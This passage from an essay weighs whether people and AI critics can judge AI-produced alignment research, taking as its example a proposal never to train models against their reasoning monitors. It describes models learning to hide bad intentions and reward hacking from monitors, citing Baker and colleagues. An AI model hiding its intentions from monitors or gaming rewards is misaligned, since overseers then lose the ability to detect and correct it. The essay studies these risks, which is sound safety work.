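These problems are less serious if people and AI critics can judge alignment research more easily than they can produce it. Leike's case for this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* relies partly on an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers and made the same decision 77% of the time. Writing a paper usually takes more than 1,000 hours, and he estimates that four reviews take about 12. But if each committee accepted a quarter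 of the papers at random, they would still agree more than 60% of the time. The papers also reported results, and two committees can agree and both be wrong.

Leike also argues that if people can't recognize good alignment research, human researchers face the same problem, because anyone who solved alignment couldn't convince the others. The argument seems right, but it doesn't show that people can recognize good alignment research.

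Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, has a more specific reason for optimism: a security hole in a program is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. Leike gives a similar example in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, in which one model writes a large program, another lists possible bugs, and a person checks whether each is real. The person doesn't need to be able to find the bugs alone.

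This can show that something is wrong, but it is less useful for showing that nothing is, since an empty list of bugs may only mean that the second model missed them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to how easy it is to check solutions. Wentworth understands Christiano to think that checking is generally easy in some sense, and says that he would also expect delegating alignment to AI to work if he shared that view.

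In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a reader objected that Christiano claims only that checking is easier than generating, and that both could still be hard. Wentworth replied that a single hard-to-verify property is enough to prevent people from handing over the work if their survival depends on it.

Wentworth's point is a good reason not to trust a finished system just because most of its properties look fine. But it also applies to systems designed by people, so it doesn't show that people would do better without AI. Christiano has also suggested a way around some hard cases. If nobody can tell whether a program will ever stop, the buyer can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. An alignment researcher could similarly accept only solutions that are easy to check. This would exclude many bad ideas, but also every good one that is hard to check.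 It also assumes that an easily checked solution exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can't tell by inspecting a powerful AI's plan whether its consequences would be good. If they could foresee everything the AI would do, it would be weaker than they are in the plan's field. He compares them to someone from the thirteenth century who sees the complete design of an air conditioner but can't work out why cold air comes out, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody had discovered.

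Someone from the thirteenth century couldn't predict what the machine would do, but could safely test it by switching it on and feeling the cold air. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for plans that nobody can safely test, made by an AI much more capable than the people judging them. It is weaker for research ideas that a person could have had or that researchers can test on a small model.

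Yudkowsky also wrote that the field of AI safety has no "recognition function" for telling real progress from noise. Safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed little before they discussed the proposals, which gives his claim some support, but after discussion, agreement rose among those who were confident. Nobody can test the claim directly, because that would require a list of which alignment ideas were real progress.

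### Carlsmith's analysis

Much of this dispute comes from treating alignment research as one activity. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three types by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement has improved. In normal science, they have to interpret results, but they can keep correcting their interpretations with experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, as in much of philosophy.

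By this definition, a great conceptual advance can still be normal science. Relativity changed how physicists thought about space and time, but they could check its mathematics and predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have been fairly good at judging normal science and poor at judging conceptual research. Alignment includes all three types. Reducing sycophancy on a benchmark is number-go-up research, studying how models hide their intentions is normal science, and deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe to deploy is at least partly conceptual.

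Carlsmith also distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A physicist can judge a textbook on string theory by reading it, while most other people have to rely on the reputation of the professors who wrote it. People usually do both. A detective may believe a suspect's long, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one so detailed, but the same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence.

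When people judge a colleague's alignment research, they usually also know that the colleague is trying to get it right. They may not know this about an AI, so they need to be better at judging the work itself. This weakens Leike's argument that people can recognize good alignment research because they already judge each other's.

But Carlsmith also thinks the task is easier than Yudkowsky suggests. The first goal is to get AI to do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and judging work at that level is easier than judging a superintelligence's plans. Carlsmith hopes to automate normal science first, then use large amounts of it to develop and test better ways of judging conceptual research. This seems the most promising approach, but a method that works on questions with known answers might not work on questions without them.

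### A proposal that the critic rejects

An example shows what better methods of judgement might achieve. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and another program, a monitor, can check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. An obvious use of the monitor is to penalize the model during training whenever the monitor finds such signs. Suppose a generator instead proposes that developers should never train a model against its monitor and should use the monitor only to observe.

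A critic whose rubric rewards reducing measured misbehaviour would probably reject this proposal because it deliberately leaves some misbehaviour in place. Yet Yudkowsky made a good argument for it, in general terms, in MIRI's list. He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. At least five methods might change the critic's verdict.

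### Argument and debate

The simplest is to let somebody argue for the idea. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving (one of Bowkis's co-authors) and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't need to find the weak point in a long argument, because the opponent has a reason to point it out. Debate should work if a false claim is harder to defend than a true one.

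In the example, one debater would explain that penalizing visible bad intentions rewards a model for hiding them. The other would reply that a model left alone may act on its bad intentions. The critic could understand both points without having thought of either, and might change its verdict from "bad idea" to "worth investigating". The proposal would then fit the third meaning of "cannot recognize", in which the critic accepts an idea after hearing an argument for it.

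Experiments show that debate can help judges answer questions correctly. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports an experiment with questions about stories that only the debaters could read and quote. People answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

Those questions had answers in the text, though, so a quotation could often settle them, but no quotation can settle whether a monitor will still work on a much more capable model. Debate can also make a bad idea more persuasive, and the critic has no experimental result to correct the mistake afterwards. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain and related pieces of evidence. Showing that one experiment is weak may therefore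 hardly change the overall probability, even though one faulty step would be enough to refute a deduction.

### Splitting the judgement into parts

A critic can also divide a hard judgement into smaller ones and check each separately, which researchers call decomposition. The table does this for the monitor proposal.

| Part of the question | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Does training against the monitor teach models to hide bad intentions? | Experiments on current models |
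| Does the monitor keep working if developers never train against it? | Experiments on current models |
| How much harm will the remaining misbehaviour do in the meantime? | Records of incidents, and some judgement |
| Will these answers still hold for much more capable models? | Judgement |

Breaking the proposal into parts shows that the critic's original objection applied only to the third part, and that it rejected the proposal without assessing the rest. It also shows that a small experiment could answer the first part.

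The last part is as hard to judge as before. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is still useful if each part is easier than the whole, but say nobody knows how often this is true in alignment. Small errors also add up. A critic that judges each of the four parts correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only about 66% of the time. If the errors aren't independent, the critic also needs to know how they are related, and Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods don't handle this well.

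Some judgements may not divide into parts that a weaker judge can understand. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone split the job into many small tasks and AI systems debated the relevant points. The top experts might likewise be unable to evaluate research by a much more capable AI.

### Training on easy cases

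If people can't judge the hard cases, a developer can train a critic on easier ones and hope it generalizes. Carlsmith describes how to test this with physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check answers only at the first two. The developer trains an AI on level 1 and tests it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well on level 3. The weak-to-strong experiments used a similar idea. The citation judge that Tong and colleagues trained on computer science also improved on physics.

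A developer could train a critic to predict the results of many past experiments on small models. The critic might learn that a measurement often becomes less reliable when training targets it. It could then rate the monitor proposal highly without anyone arguing for it, even if its training data contained no similar proposal. This would extend what the critic can recognize, whereas debate only helps it with one idea at a time.

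But the critic might have learned a different rule that gives the same answers on the easy cases, such as that researchers tend to publish surprising failures. Those cases would not show which rule it had learned. Bowkis and colleagues make a related objection. Suppose developers want an AI that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest, and they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the AI will learn to predict the results of flawed tests.

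Researchers can test whether a critic generalizes by using questions whose answers they know but the critic doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after a model's training data ends, and tasks that experts can judge but beginners can't. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments to see whether people can find them with AI help. Such tests would also measure how well debate and decomposition work. They can't include a question whose answer nobody knows, so each success only makes it more likely that the critic can handle the next level.

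### Cheap pilot experiments

A pilot experiment can provide some evidence before anyone commits to a large project. Suppose the critic gives the monitor proposal a 5% chance of being right, and a pilot then produces a result eight times as likely if the proposal is right as if it is wrong. The probability rises to about 30%, which justifies further study but is far too low to justify relying on the proposal.

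Researchers have already run experiments on this question. Carlsmith cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model against the bad intentions it expressed in its written reasoning hid its reward hacking without removing it. This result supports the proposal's main claim, so it would give a critic that had rejected the proposal on its argument alone good reason to reconsider.

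Some of the pilots have to test ideas that the critic scored badly. This is often practical for alignment researchers because, as Carlsmith points out, they can run many of their experiments at computer speed and with full access to the system they are studying.

A pilot still tests only a proxy. One of the agents' weak-to-strong methods worked well on small models but made almost no difference in Anthropic's production system. Baker and colleagues' result shows what happens when developers train today's models against a monitor, but a far more capable model might learn about the monitor in some other way and hide its bad intentions even if developers never trained it against the monitor.

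### Updating the critic on later results

Once results arrive, a developer can retrain the critic on them. A critic retrained on Baker and colleagues' experiment might give higher scores to other proposals that keep a detector separate from training. It might also reject every plan that involves training against a detector, including some good ones. Whether retraining helps therefore depends on how varied the results are.

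A developer could go further and have the pipeline seek out results that would improve the critic. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on this idea since the early 1990s. He proposed rewarding an AI for learning progress, the improvement in its ability to predict or compress what it observes. In simplified form,

reward = L(before) − L(after),

where L is the number of bits the AI needs to describe everything it has observed so far, before and after learning from it. If learning a new pattern shortens the description from 1,000 bits to 900, the reward is 100. Television static earns nothing because the AI can never find a pattern in it, and a ticking clock soon earns nothing because the AI already knows the pattern. The reward favours things that the AI doesn't understand yet but can learn to understand.

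In a research pipeline, an ordinary critic picks the ideas it predicts will work, while one rewarded for learning progress would also pick ideas whose results could correct its predictions. A critic that wrongly predicted that training against the monitor would make models honest would learn a lot from an experiment that showed otherwise. But if it gave that prediction complete confidence, it would predict that the experiment had nothing to teach it and might never choose it. To find such experiments, it would need some random trials, or a record of which kinds of experiment had contradicted its past predictions.

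Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar idea to define open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They consider a system that produces a series of artefacts, such as designs, programs or research papers, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

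- **Novelty:** for a fixed t, the artefacts keep getting harder to predict. For every later artefact T, there is an even later one, T′, for which ℓ(t, T′) is greater than ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** for a fixed T, ℓ(t, T) falls as t increases, so seeing more of the series makes artefact T easier to predict.

Suppose someone has read a laboratory's first ten papers and tries to predict the later ones. Their error might be 2 for paper 11 and 6 for paper 30, because paper 30 is less like what they have read. If reading papers 11 to 29 lowers their error for paper 30 to 3, they have learned something that makes it less surprising. A laboratory that kept producing papers that fit this pattern would be open-ended for that reader.

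Under this definition, a pipeline is open-ended for its critic if it keeps producing ideas that the critic couldn't have predicted but can learn from. A critic with fixed standards and no memory can't meet the second condition, because its predictions never improve. A pipeline with such a critic might still be open-ended for a researcher who studies its output. If its ideas became too strange for anyone to learn from, it would no longer be open-ended for people, however good the ideas were.

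Neither Schmidhuber's reward nor this definition requires an idea to be true or useful. A series of increasingly clever frauds could be novel and learnable, and so could a series of safety arguments that each made a new kind of mistake. A critic could learn to predict these arguments without learning which are sound, so it also needs results that depend on whether the arguments are sound.

Researchers can collect such results now for the first two parts of the monitor question. They must wait for more capable models to collect them for the last part, and a critic can learn from those results in time only if researchers discover that a monitor has stopped working before anyone relies on it for safety.
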